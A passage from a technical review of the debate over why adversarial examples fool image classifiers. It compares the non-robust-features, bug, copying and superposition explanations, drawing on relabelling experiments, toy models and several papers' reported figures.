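| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Transfers to a fresh network | Retrained, true labels | Retrained, shifted labels |
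|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| With ensemble, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| With ensemble, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The ensemble attack fooled its target almost as often as PGD did, but a freshly trained network outside the ten almost never gave the intended class. Networks retrained on these pictures learned to match the visible content to its wrong labels, so they classified ordinary dogs as frogs. A standard network can therefore be fooled through both non-robust features and bugs within the same budget. PGD finds the features, but Nakkiran concludes that bugs are also abundant.

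Ilyas and colleagues count this result in favour of their explanation of transfer, but the support is limited. The attack removes whatever ten ResNet-18s respond to, so it isn't very surprising that another ResNet-18 learned nothing.

### When the visible picture wins

The two PGD rows show opposite results. Under the L2 budget, the retrained network followed the perturbation slightly more often than the visible content (33.2% to 27.3%). Under the L∞ budget, it followed the visible content more often (40.4% to 23.7%).

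In a reply to Nakkiran, Engstrom and colleagues argued that if PGD leaked only a little information about non-robust features, a network trained on the fixed-target pictures would still rely mainly on what they visibly show. Their own network relied mainly on non-robust features instead, matching the true labels 43.7% of the time and the shifted ones 16.2%. By the same test, Nakkiran's L∞ network relied mainly on the visible content.

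It's hard to say why the results differ. A larger budget should strengthen the perturbation's influence, but Nakkiran's L2 budget was 2.5, five times that of Ilyas and colleagues, and the accuracy on true labels was lower. Nakkiran also used a smaller network and ten coarse PGD steps, while Ilyas and colleagues used a hundred fine ones. The L∞ budget alone can't explain the difference either. In the L∞ experiment by Kumano and colleagues, the fixed-target network gave the true label 51.5% of the time, so it gave the shifted label at most 48.5% of the time.

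Even the weakest of these results is well above what visible content could produce. With the L∞ budget, true-label accuracy was 23.7% for PGD pictures and 2.5% for pictures with nothing learnable in the perturbation. The network therefore learned something from the perturbations, but whether networks rely more on non-robust features than on visible ones depends on the set-up.

Nakkiran also pointed out that an attacker could exploit this effect by perturbing every training picture towards the next class while leaving the labels correct. Each picture of a deer would then have a "dog" perturbation and the label "deer", so the network would learn to call real dogs deer. From the original fixed-target result, Nakkiran calculated that the attack would make a network give such shifted answers 43.7% of the time, although a person checking the training set would find nothing wrong with it.

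### Fragility from wrong labels

A second construction by Nakkiran uses data with no fragile patterns. The task is to tell white squares from black ones. The squares are the size of CIFAR-10 pictures, with pixel values of +1 for white and −1 for black, plus random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel. One square in ten has the wrong label.

Every pixel of a white square is at least 0.9, so a classifier that adds up the pixels will withstand any change smaller than 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 squares until it matched 99.9% of their labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its classification of almost every test square.

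The wrong labels explain this. About 1,000 of the training squares are mislabelled, and a white square labelled "black" differs from its correctly labelled neighbours only in its faint noise. The network can match all the labels only if its output changes steeply over tiny distances. After a single pass through the data, before it had fitted the wrong labels, the network was still robust. The pixel noise is also essential, because without it the mislabelled squares would be identical to correctly labelled ones and no network could fit all the labels.

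*How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) makes the same argument more generally, for classifiers trained on data with some wrong labels. If a classifier represents its input in the right way, it can't match the wrong labels, and the classifier that fits best is both accurate and robust. With the wrong representation, it can match every label and still do well on ordinary test data, but small perturbations fool it. Among classifiers with no training errors, those trained with more label noise made more adversarial errors. The paper offers this as a partial explanation for adversarial errors on real photographs, where unusual examples may have the same effect as wrong labels.

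Researchers also disagree about what "non-robust feature" means. Nakkiran says that the squares have none under any reasonable definition that depends only on the data. Nakkiran considers the broader definition by Ilyas and colleagues vacuous, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the real data. Under that definition, the overfitted network's own score for "white" would count as a useful non-robust feature, provided it is mostly right on ordinary squares. Yet its fragility comes from fitting wrong labels and has nothing to do with how white squares differ from black ones.

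Engstrom and colleagues accept the example, and they add that networks trained on squares without wrong labels, or without overfitting, stay robust. They take this as further evidence that the training data affects fragility. That seems right, but they had set out to show that networks become fragile by learning patterns that help on new pictures, and wrong labels make a network fragile without giving it such a pattern.

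### How often an ordinary attack finds a bug

Nakkiran had to design an attack to produce bugs reliably, so it remained unclear how many bugs an ordinary attack finds. Crawford and colleagues measured this in 2026. They used "bug" to mean only a perturbation that fools the attacked network without adding or removing patterns in the data, and they used other networks to identify bugs.

They trained four copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and averaged their output probabilities, written $\tilde f$. Then they compared this average for the original picture and for the perturbed one:

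$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{\text{dog}}),\, \tilde f(x_{\text{perturbed}})\big)}{\text{average } JS \text{ between ordinary dogs and ordinary cats}}.$$

$JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for two identical sets of probabilities and grows as they diverge. If $JS_\Delta$ is close to 0, the perturbation barely changes the other networks' output, so it is probably a bug. If $JS_\Delta$ is 1, the perturbation changes their output as much as replacing the dog with a real cat would.

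To check the measure, Crawford and colleagues repeated Nakkiran's attack. New networks trained on the resulting pictures scored 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for ordinary PGD. They also altered perturbed test pictures with the slight crops, flips, rotations and colour changes that they had used in training. The network still assigned the same wrong class to ordinary PGD pictures 95.1% of the time. For pictures made to fool only one network, it did so 3.9% of the time and returned to the correct answer 85.7% of the time. Bugs therefore seem to depend more than features do on the exact arrangement of the pixels.

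The table gives the percentage of successful attacks with $JS_\Delta$ below 0.10. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers. A dash means Crawford and colleagues reported no figure for that budget.

| Network | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, CIFAR-10 | 64.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% | – | – |
| Robust, CIFAR-10 | – | – | 42.8% | 36.6% | 24.5% | 3.5% |
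| Standard, SVHN | – | 34.7% | 21.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | – |
| Robust, SVHN | – | – | 14.2% | 9.4% | 7.0% | 1.3% |

Bugs are common when the budget is very small and become rare as it grows. Their share also depends on the cut-off. At a budget of 1/255, 51.4% of the successful attacks on the standard CIFAR-10 network fall below a cut-off of 0.05, but only 23.1% fall below 0.01. Crawford and colleagues think that bugs and features lie on a continuum.

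The 0.2% at 8/255 doesn't measure how many bugs exist. At that budget, Nakkiran's ensemble attack fooled a network of the same family 98.6% of the time. Bugs still exist at larger budgets, but PGD follows the steepest gradient, which apparently leads to a feature once the budget is large enough to alter one. This may also explain why robust classifiers have larger shares of bugs at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Their features are harder to alter, so a higher proportion of the few successful attacks work in some other way.

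Bugs and features also respond to different remedies. Crawford and colleagues found that a bug usually sits in a sharp dip of the loss, where a slight random change to the picture makes the wrong answer much less probable. They then tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights at which the loss stays low even if they change a little. On CIFAR-10, it cut the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8% at 1/255 and from 39.6% to 16.2% at 3/255.

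The sharpness-aware method didn't make the features any harder to alter. The researchers used the ensemble's gradients to find the smallest perturbation that changed the network's answer. The average was 0.013 per pixel value, or about 3/255, with both standard training and the sharpness-aware method. For an adversarially trained network it was 0.051, or about 13/255. This is fairly good evidence that the two weaknesses are separate, since the sharpness-aware method reduces the bugs but leaves the features as fragile as before.

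The measure counts whatever several networks respond to as a pattern in the data. But these networks share an architecture, a training method and a training set, so a flaw that all of them have for one of those reasons would also count as a feature. Crawford and colleagues say that their assumption may fail for architectures whose training runs turn out very differently, but runs that are too alike are at least as serious a problem for the question here. Only accuracy on new photographs can show that a shared response is useful, and the argument still relies on relabelling for that evidence.

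### Learning from plainly wrong labels

The other objection is to relabelling itself. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar result without perturbations. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, so that it classified 62.5% of the training pictures correctly. Wallace then replaced every label with this network's answer and discarded the pictures it had got right. That left 18,768 ordinary photographs, all with wrong labels. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these scored 49.7% on the correctly labelled test set.

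In a stranger version, Wallace trained a network on MNIST digits to 99.1% accuracy and used it to label the Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures with these labels, without any digits, classified 91.0% of real digits correctly. This rose to 94.5% when Wallace adjusted the clothing pictures to match the average brightness and contrast of the digits.

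Wallace explains both results as distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Although the labels are wrong for the pictures, they accurately record how the first network responds, and a second network can reconstruct that behaviour from enough of them. On this view, the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues is another case of learning from a network's errors, and the perturbations aren't necessary.

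In Wallace's experiment, the first network supplies the labels and the pictures are unchanged. In "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", a random draw or a fixed rule sets the labels, and the first network determines the changes to the pixels. Wallace is right that a network can pass on what it has learned without perturbations, but randomly drawn or rule-based labels contain no record of the first network's behaviour, so anything the new network learns about that behaviour has to come through the perturbations.

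### What gets copied

Engstrom and colleagues reply that the new network can't be copying weights, since the experiment works when the two networks have different architectures. It can copy features, as they had hypothesized. If the first network's fragile directions were unrelated to the classes of real photographs, copying them would not help the new network on the test set.

They explain Wallace's result in the same way. A half-trained network may have learned that green backgrounds go with frogs, so it labels a horse on grass "frog". A second network trained on pictures labeled this way also learns to connect green with frogs. Although the horse is mislabeled, green backgrounds go with frogs often enough for the connection to help the second network classify new pictures.

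They also doubt that matching a network's outputs is enough to recover it. They say labels on 3,073 random points would be enough for a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, but a deep network is much more flexible, and they cite a failed attempt to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its outputs on random noise. Nakkiran's bug pictures are a better counterexample, because the attacked network gives almost all of them the label they have in the new training set. If labels that agree with the first network were enough to copy it, these pictures should have worked as well as ordinary PGD pictures, but the retrained network scored under 3%.

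The same result is a problem for another account that starts from the first network. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) describes real images as lying on a thin surface, with the network's decision boundary running very close to it. In its example, the boundary dips to ε below each cat image and rises to ε above each guacamole image, so the network classifies anything above the boundary as a cat. To fool the network, an attacker moves each cat image down by 2ε and each guacamole image up by 2ε.

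A new network then trains on the moved pictures with their new labels. The former guacamoles, now at +2ε, are labeled "cat", so the new boundary should pass ε below them, at +ε. The former cats, now at −2ε, are labeled "guacamole", so the boundary should pass ε above them, at −ε. Both positions match the first network's boundary. The original cats, at height zero, are therefore on the cat side again, even though the attack only moved pictures off the surface and added no cat pattern.

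This explanation is ingenious and doesn't require a hidden cat texture. But it doesn't seem to distinguish ordinary perturbations from Nakkiran's, which also move pictures across the first network's boundary. It still needs a reason why new networks recover the boundary from ordinary perturbations but not from Nakkiran's.

The proofs by Kumano and colleagues help to show what copying does and doesn't establish. Their theorem for wide networks is only about whether the new network agrees with the original, whose answers may be wrong. It also gives a more exact form for the blend of training images in a perturbation. For the simplest loss function, the perturbation for picture $x_n$ points along

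$$\frac{T}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} y_k\,\Phi(x_n, x_k)\,x_k \;+\; \xi_n,$$

where $T$ is the training time, $N$ is the number of training images $x_k$ with labels $y_k$, and $\Phi$ is a positive weight that is larger for training images similar to $x_n$. The sum comes from the data. In the simplified version of the proof, the leftover term $\xi_n$ comes from the random weights with which the network started, so it differs from one network to the next.

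The sum can grow with training time and the number of pixels, while the leftover stays about the same size. So for large images and well-trained networks, an ordinary perturbation should come mostly from the training set, with a small leftover specific to the network. An attack like Nakkiran's may exploit something similar to that leftover in deep networks, though nobody has proved it. Kumano and colleagues note that their theory covers only low-level features, meaning the training images themselves, while deep networks probably also have more abstract ones.

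Their theorem covers perturbations alone and perturbations added to pictures. More pixels help the copying in both cases. A larger budget, more examples and longer training also help, but none of them guarantees success. Perturbations added to pictures need more examples than perturbations alone.

Information from the training set can still be worthless. In their earlier paper, Kumano and colleagues trained a network on images of random noise with randomly chosen labels, so there was nothing to learn except which image had which label. They then added perturbations made with that network to 10,000 other noise images and trained a new network on the results. With 10,000 values per image, the new network gave the original noise images their arbitrary labels 99% of the time. With 100 values per image, the rate was 63%. A network trained on the same kind of noise without perturbations scored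 about 50%, the same as guessing.

Wallace gives a small example of this, using 32 random points in a plane with random labels. A new network trained only on the first network's adversarial points classified 23 of the original 32 correctly.

Perturbations can evidently pass on memorised accidents as well as real patterns, so agreement between the two networks isn't evidence of a real pattern in the data. That evidence has to come from pictures that neither network saw in training. No network could do better than chance on new noise images with random labels, but the fixed-target network of Ilyas and colleagues did far better than chance on new photographs. The copying account probably describes how relabelling works, but their main conclusion still holds, because part of what the new network copied applies to photographs in general.

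### Robust features in the random-target pictures

However, a pattern that holds for photographs in general may be robust. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much of the random-target result could come from robust features that the attack shifts slightly towards the new labels.

Goh took the ten features of a robust linear classifier trained on CIFAR-10, one for each class. Each feature is a weighted sum of the pixels, so its robustness can be calculated exactly rather than estimated with an attack that might miss something. Goh then trained a linear classifier on the random-target pictures, using only the values of these ten features for each picture. It scored 23.5% on ordinary test pictures, close to the 25.2% that Ilyas and colleagues got when a robust classifier supplied the random-target perturbations.

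Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that appears to be the score for Restricted ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 the random-target network scored 63.3%, so the leak is a larger part of the result than in Goh's comparison. The 23.5% is also a lower bound, since features from a deep robust network might leak more. But Goh tested robustness only up to an L2 distance of 0.25, half the limit used in the attack that made the pictures, so some of the ten features might not count as robust at the full limit.

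On the fixed-target pictures, the same procedure gave 6.81% accuracy, below the 10% from guessing, as expected when the robust features point to the wrong class. Goh therefore advises caution about the random-target result, but finds it plausible that non-robust features account for most of the fixed-target result.

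## The view that perturbations exploit overlapping features inside the network

Nakkiran's attack shows that one network can have weaknesses that others lack, but not what causes them. One possible cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The features then overlap, so an attacker can raise the "cat" score by slightly changing many features unrelated to cats.

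### Why sparse features can share dimensions

Researchers who study the inside of networks often describe a layer's outputs, called activations, as a sum of features. Here a feature is a property that the network represents, such as fur or a wheel. This definition is narrower than Ilyas and colleagues', which is "any function of the image". Each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and a later layer measures the feature by how far the activations extend along that direction. If all the directions are at right angles, the measurements don't affect one another, but a layer with 20 dimensions can have only 20 such directions.

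A layer can store more features if they are sparse, meaning each is absent from most pictures. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Suppose fur adds 1 to a single number and a wheel subtracts 1. A decoder that treats positive values as fur and negative values as a wheel is right unless both are present and cancel to zero. If each appears independently in 1% of pictures, that happens once in 10,000 pictures. Using the number for fur alone would miss the wheel in 1% of pictures, so sharing is much better. But the decoder must be nonlinear, because the best linear one captures only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

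In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that networks learn such arrangements in training. They trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

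Sharing causes interference. When one feature is present, the readings of all the features that overlap with it also change slightly. The network can filter out small changes by subtracting a constant from each reading and replacing negative results with zero. This works as long as few features are present at once and their effects don't all shift a reading in the same direction.

### One hundred features in twenty dimensions

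An attacker can make them push the same way. Suppose a layer stores 100 features in 20 dimensions, each with a direction $w_i$ of length 1. If the features have strengths $x_j$, a linear reading of feature $i$ gives

$$r_i = \sum_{j=1}^{100} (w_i\cdot w_j)\,x_j .$$

The overlap $w_i\cdot w_j$ is 1 when $j=i$ and 0 when the two directions are at right angles. If the directions are spread evenly over the space, any feature's squared overlaps with all 100 features add up to 100/20 = 5. Its overlap with itself contributes 1 and the other 99 contribute 4, so a typical overlap with another feature is about 0.2 in size. Shi and colleagues review a bound under which no arrangement of 100 such directions in 20 dimensions has a smaller total.

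An ordinary picture might contain five of the other features, each at strength 1. Each shifts the reading up or down by about 0.2, and the shifts partly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.45. A change with the same L2 length as those five features combined, but spread over all 99 other features in proportion to their overlaps, shifts the reading by 4.5, ten times as much.

An input change of L2 length $\delta$ can move one reading by up to $\sqrt5\,\delta$, about $2.2\delta$, compared with $\delta$ if no features overlapped. If every input may change by $\delta$, as under an L∞ budget, the reading can move by up to about $21\delta$, because the feature itself contributes $\delta$ and each of the other 99 contributes up to about $0.2\delta$.

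Small changes add up here in the same way that Goodfellow and colleagues described. Superposition would explain why a "cat" reading depends on wheels at all. But the calculation is for an attacker who can change each feature directly. In a photograph, the attacker can only change pixels, so the real effect also depends on how much small pixel changes affect each feature.

### Changing the overlap in toy networks

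Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy networks with changes up to a tenth as long as the average input. As superposition formed, vulnerability more than tripled and closely followed the number of features per dimension. More training data wouldn't necessarily help, since overlapping features can be the best solution even with unlimited sparse data. An early attempt to remove superposition by adversarial training reduced it, but eliminating it took attacks 80% as long as the input. The researchers were reluctant to say how much of this applied to real networks.

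Gorton and Lewis tested the idea by training 30 networks of the size used in the example above, which compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They varied how often each feature was present, from always to 10% of the time. Sparser features led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, though vulnerability dipped where the features had formed opposite pairs.

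Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs on which the networks are compared. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should weaken the trend, because fewer of the network's outputs respond to small changes when fewer features are present. Their second experiment avoids the problem by keeping the sparsity fixed and changing the training. Networks trained on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked inputs were less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair they examined closely, the standard network had about twice the average interference of the robust one.

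Robust networks were often harder to attack than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as their number. Adversarial training may also protect a network in some way unrelated to overlap.

### Indirect evidence from ResNet18

The true features of a real network are unknown, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time. They trained autoencoders on four ImageNet-trained ResNet18s, one standard and three robust to perturbations within different L2 budgets. With the same number of directions in use, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

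Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, because densely packed features should be harder to separate. They say they can think of no other explanation. Shi and colleagues are less convinced, because other influences on reconstruction remain untested. For example, activations that vary along only a few directions would also be easy to reconstruct, no matter how densely the features were packed into them.

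Attacks also activated more dictionary features. In the last stage of the network, the average number of active features rose from 126 on clean pictures to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under a one-step attack. In earlier stages, PGD raised the average by 12% to 39%. This increase would be expected if PGD worked through many overlapping features. But an autoencoder trained on ordinary pictures might also use more features to reconstruct any unfamiliar activations, so a comparison with other unusual pictures would help distinguish these explanations.

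The main gap, which Gorton and Lewis admit, is that they can't change the amount of superposition in a real network without changing other things too. They can make a ResNet18 more robust and check whether superposition falls, but they can't test whether reducing superposition makes it more robust. Their evidence therefore can't show how much of the vulnerability comes from superposition.

### Do attacks follow the overlaps?

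Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, avoided having to search for features by looking at the final layer, where each class has a known direction. They first used an artificial task in which each input number is evidence for one class, and the class with the most evidence is correct. A linear network had to pass this evidence through fewer dimensions than there were classes. Since they could recompute the right answer after every perturbation, they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the right one.

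For such a network, the most efficient L2 perturbation from "dog" to "cat" is

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{dog}}),$$

where $W_e$ maps the inputs into the narrow layer and $w_{\text{cat}}$ and $w_{\text{dog}}$ are the class directions. Take three classes in two dimensions, each with the same direction for storing and reading its evidence. Let "dog" be (1, 0) and "cat" (0, 1). If "truck" lies halfway between them, at (0.71, 0.71), the attack leaves the truck evidence alone. If "truck" is at (0.71, −0.71), the attack lowers the dog evidence by 1, raises the cat evidence by 1 and lowers the truck evidence by 1.41. The biggest change is then to a class that is neither the true one nor the target.

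Perturbations found by PGD matched this formula closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random directions give about 0. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two scores. A gradient attack ought to find it whether or not superposition causes the vulnerability.

The comparisons between widths are better evidence. When the narrow layer had one dimension per class, the class directions became orthogonal, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Accuracy under attack was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions but 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions, so the number of classes can't be the explanation.

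Stevinson and colleagues also used the task to study transfer. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starting weights arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When some inputs tended to occur in pairs, 33% transferred. A stronger pattern of co-occurrence led every network to nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. Correlations in the data can therefore make separate networks share a weakness even if the weakness lies in how they store features.

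They then turned to vision transformers, a type of image classifier that processes a picture as a grid of patches, and placed a narrow layer just before the final one. For each successful attack, they compared its effect on the classes other than the true one and the new one with the effect predicted from the overlaps. The CIFAR-10 results, with an L∞ budget of 2/255, were:

| Dimensions for ten classes | Correlation with predicted effect | Accuracy, ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
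|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

When the narrow layer had two dimensions, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", much as expected from the overlaps. Some of this agreement is unavoidable, because when ten scores depend on two numbers, an attack can hardly change one score without changing the others in fixed proportions. But a similar effect appeared without a narrow layer under stronger weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. The activations then varied along fewer directions, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

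The last column is harder to reconcile with the idea that superposition is the main cause. Reducing the overlap in the final layer almost removed the predicted pattern from the attacks, but the attacks worked just as well. With two dimensions, about 20% of the correctly classified pictures survived the attack, and with ten, about 15% did. Stevinson and colleagues point out that accuracy under attack stays low even where ordinary accuracy is high, so the vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity. The result also means that the attacks don't need overlap between the classes in the final layer. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary, and they didn't test whether overlap in earlier layers might still be responsible.

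### Adversarial training can add features

If superposition causes adversarial vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this on several types of network and found that adversarial training sometimes increases it.

They also used sparse autoencoders, but they counted features by how evenly the activity was divided among them. If feature $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of all the activity in the autoencoder, the effective number of features is

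$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}.$$

Four equally active features give $F=4$. If one feature accounts for 97% of the activity and the others for 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. On toy networks, where this measure could be checked against the network's weights, the correlation was 0.94.

Adversarial training increased the effective number of features by up to double on two-class tasks, but cut it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features while the deep layers gained up to four times as many. When Bereska and colleagues narrowed the network to a quarter of its width, the gain in the deep layers disappeared. They conclude that networks become robust by adding features if they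 have spare capacity and by dropping features if they don't.

This may be compatible with the ResNet18 result of Gorton and Lewis. Their networks had to learn the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, which leaves much less spare capacity than the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The two groups also measured different things, and an effective number of features doesn't measure how much the features' directions overlap. A robust network could therefore have more features, arranged in a way that makes it less vulnerable. Bereska and colleagues warn that their counts depend on the quality and settings of the autoencoder and are useful only for comparisons. Even so, the simple rule that more robust networks have less superposition seems to be wrong.

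### How a new network could learn from interference

The superposition account also has to explain the retraining result. If an attack raises the "cat" score through wheels and other unrelated features, it's not obvious why a new network trained on the attacked pictures should recognise real cats. Gorton and Lewis answer this in one line of a table, where they say the attacks "encode interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". On this account, the attack works through features the first network learned because they helped with real pictures, so a new network can learn something useful from them too.

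This answer is incomplete, because a new network can't learn anything about cats from a feature that is useful for recognising trucks. But the example with 100 features suggests how the answer might work. The best L2 attack on the "cat" reading changes every feature in proportion to its overlap with "cat". The cat feature itself changes by $0.45\delta$, and each of the others by about $0.09\delta$. Measured by squared length, only a fifth of the perturbation changes the cat feature, but that is still the largest change to any single feature.

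Now suppose a simple linear classifier learns from many such pictures with random target classes. The visible contents cancel out, and the classifier gives the cat feature about five times as much weight as any other feature when scoring "cat". The first network weights the features in the same proportions, including the interference. This weighting works well on ordinary pictures, where few features are present, so the new classifier recognises cats, but it also copies the first network's faults, much as in the proofs by Kumano and colleagues.

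The attacker could also use only the 99 features other than the cat feature. The reading would move by $2\delta$ instead of $2.2\delta$, so the attack would be almost as strong, but a new network trained on the altered images would learn nothing that helped with real cats. Nakkiran's pictures similarly fooled one network, but a new network trained on them learned almost nothing. Superposition may therefore explain the bugs better than it explains the retraining result. In this example, retraining works because part of the perturbation does correlate with cats, as Ilyas and colleagues said.

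### Making room by dropping fragile features

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) connects the two views more directly and proposes that adversarial training makes a network abandon its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so less superposition.

Elimadi used the same kind of toy network, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. The 30 strong features stood for robust features and the 70 weak ones for non-robust features. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while the standard network kept all 100 features at the two sparsest levels.

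The set-up makes this perfect match likely. The attack could change an input by a tenth of the average input length, or roughly 1 with these settings. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attacker could completely overwhelm it, and storing it would help the network little. The network also only reconstructs its inputs and predicts no labels, so, as Elimadi acknowledges, the strong and weak features only approximate robust and non-robust ones.

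In an earlier experiment in the same paper, all 100 features had the same distribution, so nothing in the data made some less robust than others. Adversarial training still made the network drop more features than standard training did. Discarding non-robust features may therefore be one way adversarial training frees space, but an adversarially trained network evidently also drops features just because they are too crowded.

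### Where the two views disagree

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as robust or non-robust by how it behaves in the data under a given perturbation budget. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in a network that gives it its own direction and fragile in one where it overlaps with others. Overlap can't explain the two-dimensional Gaussian example, where each of the two features has its own dimension and a small perturbation still fools the classifier. In the artificial evidence task, however, a network with enough dimensions resists every attack, so the data alone can't explain why narrower networks are fragile.

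The views also predict different results when a network is made larger but trained on the same data. If overlap is the main problem, the network should become more robust without adversarial training. If the data contain useful non-robust features, the larger network will keep using them and remain vulnerable. Results from the vision transformers support the second prediction, but only for the final layer. For the inner layers, Shi and colleagues leave open how common the superposition mechanism is and whether vulnerability requires it.

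Transfer distinguishes the views less well, because correlations in the data influence both which features networks learn and how they arrange them. When Stevinson and colleagues started from a transformer already trained on millions of other photographs, it reached nearly 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the order of the classes in the narrow layer varied randomly between runs. Testing attacks across these runs could help show why attacks transfer. They should transfer poorly if the reason is shared arrangements in that layer, but about as well as before if it is shared patterns in the photographs.

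## The view that non-robust features are shortcuts of one training method

In the relabelling experiments described so far, the network that supplied the perturbations and the network that learned from them had both trained on labelled pictures. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues tested whether the perturbations also help networks trained by other methods. They reason that a real feature of cats, such as the shape of the ears, should be useful whatever the training method. If a pattern helps only one method, they call it a shortcut.

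They compare such shortcuts to backdoors. If an attacker adds a small, meaningless mark to some training pictures and labels them all "cat", the classifier will learn that the mark means "cat". The mark is then useful for classification but has nothing to do with cats. The comparison is imperfect because a backdoor mark predicts nothing in pictures the attacker hasn't altered, whereas networks trained on relabelled pictures can classify untouched photographs.

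### Four training methods

Li and colleagues compared supervised learning, which uses labelled pictures, with three self-supervised methods, which use no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to represent two altered copies of the same picture similarly and different pictures differently. In masked-image modelling, the network learns to fill in missing patches of a picture. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise added to pictures.

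A self-supervised network turns a picture into a list of numbers and doesn't name a class. To measure what it had learned, Li and colleagues froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its output, using labels only at this stage. They then scored the extracted features by their relative usefulness:

$$\text{relative usefulness} = \frac{\text{test accuracy after learning from the extracted features}}{\text{test accuracy after learning from ordinary pictures}}.$$

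Dividing by the accuracy on ordinary pictures keeps a generally weak method from making every feature look bad. A feature's overall score is its lowest relative usefulness across the four methods.

They extracted the features with the filtering procedure of Ilyas and colleagues, using a robust classifier to filter for robust features and a standard one for non-robust features. Both classifiers were supervised.

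On CIFAR-10, the overall score was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. The table gives the results for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Features | Supervised | Contrastive | Diffusion | Reported worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.861 | 0.672 |
| Non-robust | 0.645 | 0.074 | 0.141 | 0.134 |

The 0.134 must be an error, since the contrastive score is lower. By the paper's own definition, the worst case is at most 0.074, which makes the difference from robust features even larger. Non-robust features kept almost two thirds of their usefulness in supervised learning but lost nearly all of it in contrastive learning.

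### Robustness under a stronger attack

Li and colleagues also disputed the finding that ordinary training on "robustified" pictures produces a fairly robust network. They tested such networks with AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks. With an L∞ budget of 4/255, a supervised network trained on robustified CIFAR-10 pictures kept 12.4% accuracy. When they made the pictures with a different robust classifier, the supervised network kept 3.5%, and the network from the worst of the four training methods kept 0.23%. They concluded that the supposedly robust features aren't robust, and that a network's vulnerability doesn't come from the data alone.

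The stronger attack explains little of this. The first of these networks kept 14.4% accuracy under PGD with 1,000 steps, only two points more than under AutoAttack. The budget matters more, because a change of 4/255 to every pixel value has an L2 length of 0.87, while Ilyas and colleagues used an L2 budget of 0.5. Under their budget, accuracy against AutoAttack was 18.9%, close to the 21.9% in the original experiment. The original result roughly holds for supervised learning, although the robustness is modest and evidently doesn't carry over to the other methods. It also depends on details of training. Without the usual random flips and crops, accuracy under the L2 attack fell to 8.2%.

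### Would a learner without labels notice the signal?

Non-robust features may score low simply because of how contrastive networks are trained. Suppose a picture of a truck has a faint cat pattern and the label "cat". The truck doesn't predict the label, so supervised training strongly favors using the faint pattern. Contrastive training doesn't use the label, and the network can tell this picture from others by the truck, so there is little pressure to represent the pattern.

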